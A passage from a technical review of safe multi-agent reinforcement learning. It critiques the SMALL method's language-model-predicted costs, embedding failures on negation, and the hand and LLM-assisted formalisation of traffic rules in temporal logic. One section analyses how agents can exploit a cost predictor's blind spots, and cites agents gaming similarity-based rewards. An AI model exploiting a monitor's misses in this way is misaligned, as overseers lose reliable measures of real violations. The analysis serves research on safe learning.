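This objective omits the budget d. That would not matter if d controlled λ, as in the standard method, but Wang and colleagues give no value for d in the AAAI version and say only that the user defines it. The preprint's settings include a Lagrangian coefficient of 0.78, presumably the starting value of λ, and a step size of 0.00001. With that step size, λ would take a thousand updates to rise from 0.78 to 0.88 if a team exceeded its budget by 10 in every round. Gu and colleagues used the same coefficient with a step size a hundred times larger. SMALL's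 multiplier probably behaved much like a fixed penalty, unless the excess cost or the number of updates was very large.

### One time step for two agents

In this example, the rule is "Lava and grass are safe, but stay out of the water", and the condensed version still mentions lava. Agent 1 is standing in water, which breaks the rule, and Agent 2 is standing on lava, which is allowed. The similarities below are invented, but the rest follows from the formulas.

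| | Agent 1, on water | Agent 2, on lava |
|---|---|---|
| Ground-truth cost | 1 | 0 |
| Similarity to the rule | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Judge's flag | 1 | 0 |
| Predicted cost | 0.8 | 0 |
| Cost from similarity alone | 0.8 | 0.7 |

If the team earns a reward of 2 at this step and λ is 0.78, the step contributes 2 − 0.78 × 0.8, or about 1.38, to the objective. Without the judge, the total cost would be 1.5 and the contribution would fall to 0.83. The team would lose 0.55 because agent 2 did something the rule explicitly allows.

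The judge can also be wrong. If the words "Hazard detected!" lead it to answer "Yes" for agent 2, the false penalty returns. If it answers "No" for agent 1, the predicted cost is zero despite a real violation and a high similarity. Because the judge's answer is multiplied by the similarity, a correct "Yes" also adds no cost when the similarity is zero or negative.

### Why similarity alone is not enough

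In the example, the lava description is similar to the rule because the rule mentions lava. The word "safe" reverses the meaning, but text encoders are often poor at registering such reversals. Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested nine encoders on the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", a paraphrase of it and its negation. Eight placed the headline closer to the negation, and the ninth scored the two equally. On a larger collection of sentences, the encoders placed a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation in about 77% of cases when people had rated the paraphrase as almost equivalent. With looser paraphrases, the negation was closer about half the time.

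Longer texts make the problem worse because one small word has less influence on the embedding. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) describes two long sentences that differ by only two words and have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Negating one of them raised the similarity to 0.98.

The encoders may still represent negation. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) examined encoders that place images and text in the same space and found that adding "not" moves a text's vector in a fairly consistent direction, but that this movement has little effect on the similarity score. Cao's remedy also suggests that the embeddings contain this information, since giving more weight to the components that carry negation improves results without retraining the encoder. If the information is present but barely affects the cosine similarity, adding a model that takes both texts as input is a sensible repair.

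Condensing the rule can also help. If the language model shortens it to "Avoid water", the text no longer mentions lava, so an agent walking on lava should look less like it is breaking the rule. But the rule allows an agent to stand next to water, and the description of that agent mentions both water and a nearby hazard. That description will probably still be very similar to "Avoid water".

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards*, found the same weakness in agents learning to follow instructions in games and grid worlds, where the reward was the similarity between an instruction and the agent's behaviour. Scores remained high when the researchers negated the instruction, reversed the recorded behaviour or swapped the order of two tasks. Too high a score encourages agents to do something that merely resembles the task when similarity is a reward, but discourages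 them from doing things the rule allows when it is a cost. Using similarity alone to predict costs should therefore produce agents that are safe but achieve little.

### Results

Wang and colleagues tested SMALL in grid worlds, in continuous navigation with simulated robots, and on a simulated motorway. They compared SMALL-MAPPO and SMALL-HAPPO with ordinary MAPPO and HAPPO, averaging results over three random seeds. On the grid, the SMALL versions had the same rewards within the error bars and far fewer violations. In the navigation tests, which covered three kinds of robot and three levels of difficulty, their rewards remained competitive, again with far fewer violations. On the motorway, they reduced violations of all four traffic rules, though rewards were about 10–15% lower in some cases. Some loss is unsurprising there because part of the driving reward is for speed.

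The most detailed results come from one task in which two agents each steer a four-legged "Ant" robot through the easy layout. Cost here is the ground-truth violation count, which the agents did not receive during training.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAPPO | 12.5 ± 2.4 | 22.4 ± 4.0 |
| SMALL-HAPPO | 11.6 ± 2.1 | 5.8 ± 4.2 |
| With random constraint vectors | 13.9 ± 2.7 | 34.5 ± 5.8 |
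| Without fine-tuning the encoder | 6.3 ± 3.4 | 10.5 ± 3.9 |
| Without the language model | 12.5 ± 2.5 | 10.8 ± 3.7 |
| Without the descriptor | 7.9 ± 3.1 | 9.6 ± 4.0 |
| Without the yes/no flag | 5.1 ± 1.5 | 4.8 ± 1.1 |

SMALL-HAPPO had about three quarters fewer violations than HAPPO (5.8 compared with 22.4), and its reward was about 7% lower. These results come from only three seeds, but the drop in violations is large compared with the spread between runs.

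#### What the comparison with HAPPO can show

In the AAAI version, Wang and colleagues give MAPPO and HAPPO the rule's embedding as an extra input to make the comparison fair. But these agents are not penalized for breaking the rule. A HAPPO agent might receive a perfect representation of "avoid the blue circles" and still have no reason to avoid them, since driving through them does not reduce its reward.

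The comparison shows that training on SMALL's predicted costs leads to fewer violations than training on no costs. This is useful to know because badly predicted costs could easily have had no effect. But the comparison does not show that every part of SMALL is necessary. A short program that searches the descriptor's text for the forbidden object's name would also produce a penalty, and might do well in environments with so few kinds of hazard. The comparison also does not show how much safety is lost by using predicted costs instead of a hand-written cost function. The preprint includes baselines trained on ground-truth costs to test this, but only on the hard layout with four Ant robots, and the AAAI version omits them.

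#### Random vectors

The AAAI version adds a test in which Wang and colleagues replaced the rule's embedding with a random vector of the same length. Violations rose to 34.5, about 50% more than with HAPPO. They conclude that SMALL's improvement comes from understanding language rather than from having extra inputs. They attribute the slightly higher reward to random vectors encouraging exploration.

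The test shows that the embedding has to carry information, but it is weaker evidence of understanding. A random vector with hundreds of components is nearly at right angles to almost any other vector, so its cosine similarity with a description is usually close to zero. If the random vector also replaced the rule in the cost formula, even a correct "Yes" from the judge would usually have been multiplied by a number near zero, leaving the agents with almost no penalty. That would explain why they were unsafe without showing much about how well the real embedding represents the rule. A better test would use the embedding of a different rule, such as one about collisions when the actual rule is about blue circles.

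#### Removing one part at a time

Without fine-tuning, reward fell by almost half and violations nearly doubled, so fine-tuning on even 30 triplets appears to help. The preprint attributes the worse results to worse predictions by the language model. This explanation is hard to follow, because the judge reads text and does not use the embeddings. More likely, the similarity scores became less reliable, or the policies received a less useful representation of the rule.

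Removing the descriptor had a similar effect, which suggests that SMALL depends heavily on it. The raw text contains many details irrelevant to the rule, which seem to make the comparison less accurate. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptor is hand-engineered and brittle when the observation format changes or someone adds a new sensor.

Without the flag, the agents had the fewest violations and the lowest reward, less than half that of full SMALL. This is the overcaution one would expect from similarity alone. In this test, the judge more than doubled the reward by stopping SMALL from penalising harmless behaviour, but it did not make the agents safer.

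The version without the language model is harder to interpret. It earned as much reward as HAPPO and had 10.8 violations, almost twice as many as full SMALL. Wang and colleagues describe its performance as closer to that of algorithms without safety measures, although it had fewer than half of HAPPO's violations. Removing the judge also removes the flag, so this version and the one without the flag should both calculate cost from similarity alone. Yet the agents were bold in this version and timid in the other. In the preprint, a single component both condenses the rule and judges violations, so removing it may have removed the condensing step too. In that case, the result would be evidence that condensing helps. But the AAAI version says that only the judge was removed in this test, which leaves the difference unexplained.

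Nobody ran the obvious test of removing the similarity score and keeping the flag, so that every "Yes" cost exactly 1. This version would be simpler than SMALL, would not need an encoder to predict costs, and would make the budget easier to interpret. Lou and colleagues got poor results from asking a language model directly, but their models are old, so those results do not settle the matter. Without this test, it is unclear what the similarity score adds once there is a judge.

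#### What changed between the versions

The preprint used Llama3-8B as its judge, while the AAAI version names Qwen3-0.6B, a model less than a tenth of the size. SMALL queries the judge for every agent at every step, so a smaller judge greatly reduces the computation it needs. The published results do not establish whether the smaller model judges equally well. The figures for full SMALL and all four ablations, including the spreads between runs, are identical in the two versions after rounding. Training again with another judge would almost certainly have changed some of them, so Wang and colleagues probably carried the table over from the preprint. In that case, the table provides no evidence of how accurate the smaller judge is.

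The AAAI version adds the driving tasks and drops the preprint's test with four agents. In that test, Wang and colleagues doubled the number of Ant robots and again found slightly lower rewards and far fewer violations for SMALL. But on the easy and medium layouts, the baselines' violations also declined during training, especially HAPPO's. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rule's embedding helped these agents understand the constraint, which seems unlikely because they received no penalty from which to learn its meaning. The agents may instead have learned to cross hazards faster. The environment adds a cost for every step spent in a hazard, so faster crossings would lower their costs even if they never learned to avoid hazards.

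### Why a budget on predicted cost does not limit violations

Suppose a future version of SMALL set a budget and met it exactly. That would limit K̂, the predicted cost, but the person who wrote the rule cares about K, the ground-truth cost. With cᵢₜ for agent i's ground-truth cost at time t, the two are related by

K(π) = K̂(π) + E[ Σₜ γᵗ Σᵢ (cᵢₜ − ĉᵢₜ) ]

The last term is the expected discounted total of the costs the predictor missed, minus its false alarms. Even if K̂ is within the budget d, the true cost can exceed d by as much as this term. Calculating the term requires ground-truth costs, and its value depends on the policy π, which changes throughout training.

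That dependence is the most serious problem. Suppose a team can take two routes. On the slow route, it breaks the rule 4 times and the judge catches every violation, each with a similarity of 0.8, so the predicted cost is 3.2. On the shortcut, it breaks the rule 20 times, but the descriptions there are misleading and the judge catches only one violation, so the predicted cost is 0.8. If the budget is 2 and we ignore discounting, only the shortcut satisfies the constraint. Training will therefore lead the team to take the shortcut, even though it has five times as many violations. Testing the judge on early policies might not reveal the problem if those policies mostly took the slow route, where the judge catches every violation.

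Learning agents do find weaknesses of this kind. Huang and colleagues observed agents in the game Montezuma's Revenge collecting similarity-based rewards through easy actions, such as moving in a particular direction, instead of carrying out the harder actions in their instructions. A missed violation creates the same incentive as an undeserved reward, because both make bad behaviour score higher than it should.

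Even if the judge were always right, the number of violations that a budget allows would depend on the similarity scores. Discounting widens the gap between the budget and the actual count. The preprint sets the discount factor γ to 0.95, so an agent with the maximum predicted cost of 1 at every step would never accumulate a discounted cost of more than 20, even if it broke the rule 1,000 times in a 1,000-step episode.

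In *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, agents train largely inside a learned simulator that predicts their costs, so they too can exceed a limit while their predicted costs stay within it. The method still trains the policy on predicted costs but adjusts the multiplier λ according to costs measured in real episodes. This protects against errors of scale. If every prediction is half the true cost, for example, the measured cost stays above the limit and λ keeps rising until the policy changes.

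Applied to SMALL, this would help with wording that lowers all the similarities, but not with the two routes. The shortcut's measured cost would be far above the budget, so λ would rise. But a higher λ would penalize the slow route even more than the shortcut, because the slow route's predicted cost is four times as high. Changing λ cannot fix this, because the predictor ranks the two routes in the wrong order. Measuring the real cost would also require either the hand-written check that SMALL is designed to avoid or people to review a sample of episodes.

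SMALL trains a network to forecast how much cost each agent will accumulate from its current state, and it uses these forecasts to update the policy. The forecasts can be wrong even when the cost function is correct. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) identifies forecasts that are too low as a key reason agents break constraints during training, even when a safe policy exists. In SMALL, such errors would add to any mistakes by the judge or the encoder.

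Existing guarantees do not close these gaps. Gu and colleagues proved that every policy produced in training satisfies its constraints under an idealised procedure with sufficiently small policy updates, which practical algorithms only approximate. Their theorem also applies to costs supplied by the environment. If SMALL's predictions replaced those costs, the theorem would guarantee only that the predicted costs stay within their limits.

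Wang and colleagues acknowledge in the abstract of the AAAI version that SMALL "does not provide formal safety guarantees". They describe its safety as empirical, since violations fall but do not reach zero. As a next step, they propose combining predicted costs with shields or other certified safety layers that operate while the agents run. To build a shield, though, someone would first have to translate the natural-language constraint into a formal rule.

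## Translating traffic rules into formal logic

SMALL's judge reinterprets the written rule for every agent at every time step, and nobody reads most of its answers. Supporters of formal logic would rather translate the rule once into a formula that people can read, test on recorded or simulated driving, and correct before any agent trains under it.

In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL* (2017), Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues divided this work into codification and concretisation. Codification produces the formula but leaves terms such as "overtaking" undefined. They considered concretisation, their name for grounding, the harder part.

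### Operators for time

A temporal formula starts from propositions, which are statements that are true or false at each moment, such as "the car is in the left lane". The connectives ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or") and → ("if … then") combine them, and temporal operators specify when the result has to hold.

| Operator | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| G p | p is always true from now on | G ¬collision |
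| F p | p is true eventually, now or later | F stopped |
| F[0,T] p | p is true at some moment within T seconds | F[0,3] stopped |
| G[0,T] p | p is true throughout the next T seconds | G[0,3] stopped |

Linear temporal logic (LTL) has operators for "always" and "eventually" but none for durations. A car that stops an hour later still satisfies the LTL rule "If the light is red, the car eventually stops." A translator could set a deadline by counting time steps, but the formula would then change whenever the sampling rate did. Metric temporal logic (MTL) adds the time intervals shown in the last two rows. Gressenbuch and Althoff (2021), in *Predictive Monitoring of Traffic Rules*, explain that traffic-rule researchers adopted MTL to overcome LTL's discrete notion of time.

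Signal temporal logic (STL) also has time intervals, but it works directly on measured quantities and can give the margin by which a rule is met or broken, as well as whether it is met. For the rule "always keep at least 30 metres from the car in front", measured distances of 42, 35 and 28 metres give margins of 12, 5 and −2. The score for the whole drive is the lowest margin, −2. Zheng and colleagues use this kind of margin as the cost in training.

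### Rule 264, clause by clause

Rule 264, in the Highway Code's *Motorways (253 to 274)*, begins: "Keep in the left lane unless overtaking." The direct translation is

G(¬left → overtaking)

or, in words, whenever the car is outside the left lane, it is overtaking. The formula is short and close to the original sentence, but its effect depends almost entirely on how someone defines "overtaking".

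Rizaldi and colleagues define overtaking by lane position. It starts when the car first touches the lane divider and ends when the car is fully back in its original lane. Their detector uses only the car's own lane changes and does not check whether it passed another vehicle. Under this definition, a car that moves out on an empty motorway and returns twenty minutes later counts as overtaking the whole time, so it obeyed the rule. The detector also has to wait for the car to return before it can label the manoeuvre. That is acceptable for analysing a vehicle's black box, one of the uses they had in mind, but a shield has to decide before the car moves out.

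A narrower definition would count a car as overtaking only while it is closing on a slower vehicle or driving alongside it. A program can check that immediately. But overtaking would then end as soon as the car had passed, when it is still in the wrong lane and needs a few seconds to return, so the formula would penalise every overtaking manoeuvre, however well the car was driven.

#### The duty to return

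Under the same rule, overtaking drivers should "return to the left lane when it is safe to do so". A first attempt might be G(safe_back → F left), meaning that whenever it is safe to return, the car eventually does. This formula rules out almost no driving behaviour, because drivers normally leave a motorway by a slip road on the left and so end up in the left lane anyway.

Rizaldi and colleagues had the opposite problem with the equivalent German rule, which requires drivers to return "as soon as possible". Their formula required the car to start merging exactly when returning was safe. They tested it on a simulated overtaking manoeuvre from an automated driving controller, and the car failed because returning was already safe at a moment when it was not merging. They then weakened the formula to require only that merging be safe whenever the car merges. The manoeuvre passed, but a car that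 never returned would also pass, because the weaker formula forbids unsafe returns without requiring the car to return.

A deadline avoids both problems, but it should forbid the car from staying out for ten seconds in a row during which it could have returned. If the car instead had to be back within ten seconds of the first safe moment, it might have to cut in after the gap had closed.

#### Stopped vehicles

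Rule 264 also covers people and vehicles stopped on the hard shoulder or in an emergency area. A driver in the left lane should move into the next lane, if that is safe, to give them more space. Under the first formula, this move is a violation because the car leaves the left lane without overtaking. An exception would only permit the move, whereas the rule makes it a duty. If a translator adds the duty without relaxing the first formula, the car violates one of the two whether it moves over or stays in its lane.

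A fuller version has three clauses:

1. Moving out: G(move_out → (slower_ahead ∨ stopped_near))
2. Coming back: G F[0,T₁](left ∨ passing ∨ stopped_near ∨ ¬safe_back)
3. Making room: G F[0,T₂](¬left ∨ ¬stopped_near ∨ ¬safe_out)

The first clause allows a car to leave the left lane only if there is a slower vehicle ahead or a stopped one nearby. A driver breaks the second by spending T₁ seconds outside the left lane without passing anyone, when no stopped vehicle is nearby and it is safe to return. Similarly, a driver breaks the third by staying beside the hard shoulder when the next lane is free.

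Running the formulas on simple cases is a quick way to find mistakes. Here the first formula uses the narrower definition of overtaking, T₁ is 10 seconds, and T₂ is 4 seconds.

| What the car does | First formula | Three clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Overtakes a lorry and returns promptly | Broken | Kept |
| Moves over for a recovery truck and returns promptly | Broken | Kept |
| Overtakes, then stays out for ten minutes on an empty road | Broken | Broken (clause 2) |
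| Stays left past a recovery truck with the next lane free | Kept | Broken (clause 3) |

#### What the translator has to invent

The three clauses contain many decisions that the Highway Code leaves to drivers.

| Term | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|
| left | Whether a car straddling the line is in the left lane, and whether a hard shoulder open to traffic becomes the left lane |
| slower_ahead | How much slower the other vehicle must be, and how far ahead |
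| passing | When overtaking begins and ends |
| safe_back, safe_out | How much space the car needs in front and behind, at what speeds |
| stopped_near | How slow counts as stopped, and how near counts as near |
| T₁, T₂ | How long the car may take |

These choices can determine whether a driver breaks the rule. Suppose a car travelling at 31 metres per second (about 70 miles per hour) has passed the first of two lorries in the left lane, which are 200 metres apart and travelling at 25 metres per second. Say the car needs 30 metres of clearance in front of the first lorry before it can return, and "passing" the second begins 60 metres behind it. Ignoring the car's length, that leaves 110 metres in which it could be in the left lane. It gains 6 metres per second on the lorries, so it covers this stretch in about 18 seconds. A driver who stays out breaks the rule if T₁ is 10 but obeys it if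 T₁ is 20. A driver who returns has to move out again soon, and rule 268 includes an instruction not to "weave in and out of lanes to overtake".

Some combinations of numbers can also make a clause impossible to break. If "near" means within 200 metres, a car at this speed reaches the stopped vehicle in about six and a half seconds. Setting T₂ to 10 would then make the third clause useless, because no car would be near the stopped vehicle long enough to break it. Each number looks reasonable by itself, so a reviewer could easily miss this.

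Neighbouring rules add further exceptions. A driver may have to leave the left lane because a red X closes it (rule 258) or because it leads off the motorway (rule 266). The Highway Code's wording also distinguishes legal prohibitions from advice. Rule 265, which keeps trailers and heavy lorries out of the right-hand lane of most motorways, uses "MUST NOT" and cites legislation. Rule 264 uses "should" for its two further duties and cites no legislation. Temporal logic does not make this distinction, so somebody has to decide separately whether to block violations or merely discourage them.

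### How far is a safe distance?

"Safe" is the most consequential of these terms, and German researchers have defined it precisely enough to compare their answers. *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2020), by Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues, calculates the distance that a car needs in order to stop in time if the car in front brakes as hard as possible:

d = v² / 2b − u² / 2c + vτ

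Here v and b are the following car's speed and strongest braking, u and c are those of the car in front, and τ is the following car's reaction time. Maierhofer and colleagues assume braking of 10 metres per second squared for the following car and 10.5 for the car in front, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds. If both cars travel at 30 metres per second (108 kilometres an hour), the formula gives 45 − 42.9 + 9, or about 11 metres. Rizaldi and colleagues use a formula that is equivalent in this situation, but their example has equal braking for both cars and a reaction time of one second, which gives 30 metres.

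Both differ widely from the guidance given to human drivers. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) mentions a German rule of thumb that the gap in metres should be half the speed in km/h, which gives 54 metres here. The common two-second guideline gives 60 metres. An automated car may well react in 0.3 seconds, so 11 metres is not necessarily a mistake, but it assumes near-perfect brakes on a dry road and might make the driver in front uncomfortable.

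The survey describes two other ways to choose thresholds. One study analysed hundreds of lane changes to find how far a car usually has to move sideways before it interferes with others. Another allowed cars to exceed speed limits by 5% to match how police enforce them. Both methods bring the formula closer to how people normally drive, which may not be legal.

### Formalising by hand

The early work was about liability. In *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), Rizaldi and Althoff argued that when two automated vehicles collide, a vehicle proved always to satisfy the traffic rules cannot be responsible. They formalised some of the motorway rules in the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, an international treaty, using Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs step by step.

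Two years later, Rizaldi and colleagues wrote three LTL formulas for the paragraph on overtaking in the StVO, Germany's road traffic regulations, based on commentaries and court decisions. They used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that their programs for detecting lanes and checking distances match the mathematical definitions, then generated the monitoring code automatically. They tested it on the single simulated manoeuvre described above, which at first satisfied two of the three formulas. A proof assistant can show that the code correctly implements a definition of "safe distance", but not whether a court would accept that definition.

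#### Rules for motorways

Maierhofer and colleagues combined the StVO, the Vienna Convention, court decisions and advice from lawyers. They worked in four steps:

1. Extract the relevant rules from the legal sources.
2. Rewrite each one precisely, still in ordinary language.
3. Define the propositions and functions it needs, such as whether two cars share a lane.
4. Combine these into an MTL formula.

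The second step lets lawyers check the interpretation without learning temporal logic. It also forces the engineers to write down exceptions that the statute leaves implicit. For example, a car that keeps a safe distance may lose it through no fault of its own when another driver cuts in. Maierhofer and colleagues give it three seconds to recover. Simplified slightly, their rule is

G((same_lane ∧ in_front ∧ ¬O[0,3] cut_in) → safe_distance)

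where O[0,3] means "at some moment in the last three seconds". The three seconds are one of more than twenty values that they list as user-defined parameters. Others define congestion as at least three vehicles ahead in the same lane travelling at no more than 10 kilometres an hour, and let a car in congestion pass traffic on its left by up to 20 kilometres an hour. Rule 268 of the Highway Code contains a similar exception for congested traffic but gives no speeds.

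They ran the rules on recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles, each lasting several seconds.

| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Safe distance | 62.9% |
| Speed limits | 77.9% |
| No unnecessary braking | 94.9% |
| No illegal passing on the right | 99.2% |
| Emergency lane in congestion | 100% |
| All the rules tested | 36.6% |

The last figure could equally mean that Germans drive badly or that some formulas are stricter than the law as courts apply it, and we cannot tell which from the data. The perfect score for emergency lanes is not evidence that drivers follow the rule, because the recordings contained no situation in which they had to form one, and a formula of the form "if A then B" is true whenever A is false. Maierhofer and colleagues point out that the formula at least raised no false alarms.

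#### Rules for intersections

The same problem affects *Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (2022), in which Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff covered stop signs, traffic lights, right of way and left turns. About 90% of vehicles in their recordings of real traffic obeyed the stop-sign rule, but most of the vehicles never passed a stop sign and so counted as obeying it. If a fifth of the vehicles had passed one, half of those would have broken the rule.

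Many drivers rolled slowly through, and some stopped on or just past the line. But the formula also requires the car to stay below 0.1 metres per second for three seconds, another user-defined value. A driver who stops completely for two seconds therefore breaks the formalised rule, even though a police officer might accept the stop. To test situations missing from their recordings, Maierhofer and colleagues built scenarios by hand for every rule, including some with deliberate violations. This is probably the most useful practice to copy from their work, because it tests whether a formula detects the behaviour it is supposed to forbid.

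The intersections were also simpler than real ones. The rules leave out pedestrians, cyclists, buses and signals from police officers, and they assume that the automated car has an unobstructed view. Anyone who reuses the formulas inherits these simplifications, which are not stated in the formulas.

#### Exceptions and conflicts

The German rule closest to rule 264 is the rule to keep right, which Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) translated into LTL in *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*. Drivers may depart from it in dense traffic, but the law doesn't specify how dense the traffic must be. Esterle and colleagues put exceptions into the "if" part of the formula, so that the duty applies only when no exception does. This works well for a few exceptions, but the formula becomes hard to read when there are many.

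The alternative is to rank rules. *Extending Urban Multi-Lane Spatial Logic to Formalise Road Junction Rules* (2021) describes earlier work on the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, which resolved exceptions and conflicts by giving some rules priority over others. Manas and colleagues discuss a more general version, the rulebook, in which avoiding a collision outranks staying in lane. A car may then cross a solid line to avoid an obstacle, and the system can record which higher-ranked rule justified crossing it. Someone still has to choose the ranking, but others can see that choice.

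Software can help find conflicts between rules. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes turning each rule into a timed automaton, a diagram of states and transitions with clocks, and running the automata side by side to identify rules that may conflict. *Semantic Consistency and Correctness Verification of Digital Traffic Rules* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) checks MTL rules by combining equivalence verification, which tests whether two versions of a rule mean the same thing, with model checking, which searches a model of the system for behaviour that breaks a formula. A check of this kind should catch the clash between keeping left and making room for a stopped vehicle, but it would not detect that T₁ should have been 20.

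### Language models as translators

Wang and colleagues object to hand-written cost functions because people cannot keep up with a large rulebook that keeps changing. The same objection applies to hand-written formulas, and since 2024 several groups have tried to address it by having language models write the first draft.

Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke (2024) built TR2MTL, which translates traffic rules into MTL. They collected 50 pairs of rules and formulas from sources including the StVO and the Vienna Convention. TR2MTL prompts a language model with worked examples that show each reasoning step from the rule's wording to the formula, and a person then reviews the output. With this prompting, GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly, compared with 43.75% without the intermediate steps. Those percentages match 35 and 21 correct translations out of 48, so the improvement is large even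 for a small test. But a reviewer would still have to find and repair more than a quarter of the formulas, and finding a subtle mistake in someone else's formula can take as long as writing a new one.

#### Court decisions in Prolog

*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4.1 to translate 20 traffic rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. German courts have derived all 20 from a single road marking, the solid white line. One long prompt covers four stages. The model first identifies who is doing what, under which conditions, and whether the rule forbids, permits or requires it. It then describes the road scene, including facts implicit in the rule, such as the line separating opposing traffic. Next, it maps the description to logical predicates, and finally it writes the program with an explanation.

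They compared this with two simpler prompts, each containing 19 translated examples. One prompt used the original wording of the rules, and the other used a more regular form of English. People judged whether each program ran and was faithful to the rule.

| Method | Correct out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Four stages | 15 |
| Original wording, with examples | 12 |
| Regular English, with examples | 11 |

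The four-stage prompt's lead over the second method could easily be due to chance. The two methods disagreed on only five rules, and the four-stage prompt did better on four of them. All three methods also received 60 predicates taken from earlier manual translations, so people had already done some of the difficult work of choosing a vocabulary.

One baseline mistranslated a lane for traffic either going straight or turning left as a lane for traffic doing both at once. All three methods failed on a rule against starting to overtake where the road is so narrow that the driver would have to cross the line, because they lost the causal link between the narrow road and the prohibition. All three also failed on two rules that are not instructions to a driver. One states that crossing the line does not violate a separate ban on overtaking, and the other covers what pedestrians may assume about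 oncoming traffic.

Even a correct translation may not be usable. Two of the methods were marked correct on the rule that drivers may cross the line "only in exceptional cases", although nobody has defined those cases. Zin and colleagues acknowledge that the model tends to produce terms like "safe_distance" without specifying a distance. In Rizaldi's terms, the model codifies the rule but does not concretise it. Prolog has no built-in temporal operators, so "Stop until the light turns green" tended to become a permanent prohibition. The programs captured many exceptions introduced by "unless" but did not consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

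#### Which rules apply here?

In all of this work, someone has already picked out the relevant rule. An autonomous car has to do that itself, hundreds of times per journey. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, using four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard, which they divided into 310 provisions.

Their system describes roads and traffic with a hierarchy of 227 tags, such as "T-intersection". For each provision and tag, a small language model, Qwen3-8B, decides whether the provision describes a scenario with that feature. Without further training, the model found 95.6% of the correct tags (recall), but only 19.3% of the tags it chose were right (precision). It relied on which features usually occur together, so a provision that mentioned traffic lights also got the tags for intersections and crosswalks. Jian and colleagues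 then trained a short sequence of numbers for each tag, which they add to the model's input to make the tag's meaning more precise. Precision rose to 76.3%, while recall stayed almost the same.

The system retrieves a provision only if the current scene has every one of its tags. A missing tag therefore makes a provision apply too widely, and the car becomes overcautious. A superfluous tag keeps the system from retrieving the provision in some scenes where it applies, so violations there go undetected. If the model assigns the tags, superfluous tags are more common than missing ones, since about a quarter of the tags it assigns are wrong and it misses only about 5% of the correct ones.

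Qwen3-8B then rewrites the retrieved provisions as lists of things the car must do and must not do. Jian and colleagues compared these lists with requirements derived by hand for 896 combinations of tags, drawn from 5,897 recorded scenarios. The lists scored 0.733 for duties and 0.772 for prohibitions, about twice the scores of the best alternatives. Jian and colleagues report the improvements as 36.9% and 38.2%, but these are differences in percentage points. The scores measure shared words, so "reduce speed to 80 km/h" would score 0.8 against "reduce speed to 40 km/h", above the system's average, because four of the five words match.

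The requirements also remain in ordinary language, so a shield could not enforce them without further translation. Still, Jian and colleagues built a working monitor and installed it in 20 automated vehicles at a national competition, where the vehicles drove on real roads among simulated traffic. The monitor found that 85% of the vehicles made illegal manoeuvres across lane markings and more than half failed to yield properly. Experts confirmed its results. The organisers had designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so the rates are a poor guide to ordinary driving, but the trial shows that a monitor based on legal text can run in real time.

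All three studies used models much weaker than the best of late 2026, and newer ones may confuse "and" with "or" less often. But when a sentence gives no deadline, even a better model can only propose one, and a person has to decide whether to accept it.

#### Changing countries

Language models look especially attractive for vehicles that cross borders, since a developer could replace one country's traffic code with another's without changing the rest of the system. Jian and colleagues attached legal requirements to maps of robotaxi areas in both China and the United States, but they reported accuracy only for Chinese law. Manas and colleagues warn that language models may invent rules or misread exceptions. They describe a more cautious option in which legal experts write each rule in a restricted form of English, and an ordinary program converts it to MTL the same way every time.

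Formulas written by hand do not transfer automatically between countries either. Both studies by Maierhofer and colleagues assume that traffic drives on the right and suggest that adapting their formulas to left-hand traffic would be easy. That is true for lane positions, but a mirrored version of the German keep-right rule would keep an exception for dense traffic that Britain's rule 264 does not have. It would also omit the British duty to move over for vehicles on the hard shoulder.

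## Enforcing a formal rule on agents that learn

Engineers who have a formula for a rule can use it to train agents or to restrict their actions. In training, the formula supplies a cost for a Lagrangian objective, much as SMALL's predictions do, but this cost is calculated from measurements instead of a language model's judgement. To restrict actions, engineers combine the formula with a model of the environment to build a shield, which blocks actions that would break the rule. A shield can prevent all violations if the environment model is correct, but each added agent makes it harder to build.

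### Robustness as a cost

Signal temporal logic gives a behaviour a signed margin, called its robustness, which is negative when the behaviour breaks the rule. The logic defines the robustness of a rule p, written ρ(p), from the robustness of its parts.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| x ≥ c | x − c |
| ¬p | −ρ(p) |
| p ∧ q | The smaller of ρ(p) and ρ(q) |
| p ∨ q | The larger of ρ(p) and ρ(q) |
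| G p | The smallest value of ρ(p) over time |
| F p | The largest value of ρ(p) over time |

For three robots A, B and C, the rule "agents always stay at least one metre apart" becomes

G(AB ≥ 1 ∧ AC ≥ 1 ∧ BC ≥ 1)

where AB is the distance between A and B in metres, and so on. The margin at each time step is the distance between the closest pair, minus 1.

| Time step | AB | AC | BC | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
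| 1 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 1.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.1 | −0.3 |

The G operator takes the smallest margin, so the robustness of the whole run is −0.3. If the cost is zero when robustness is positive and equals the shortfall otherwise, this run has a cost of 0.3.

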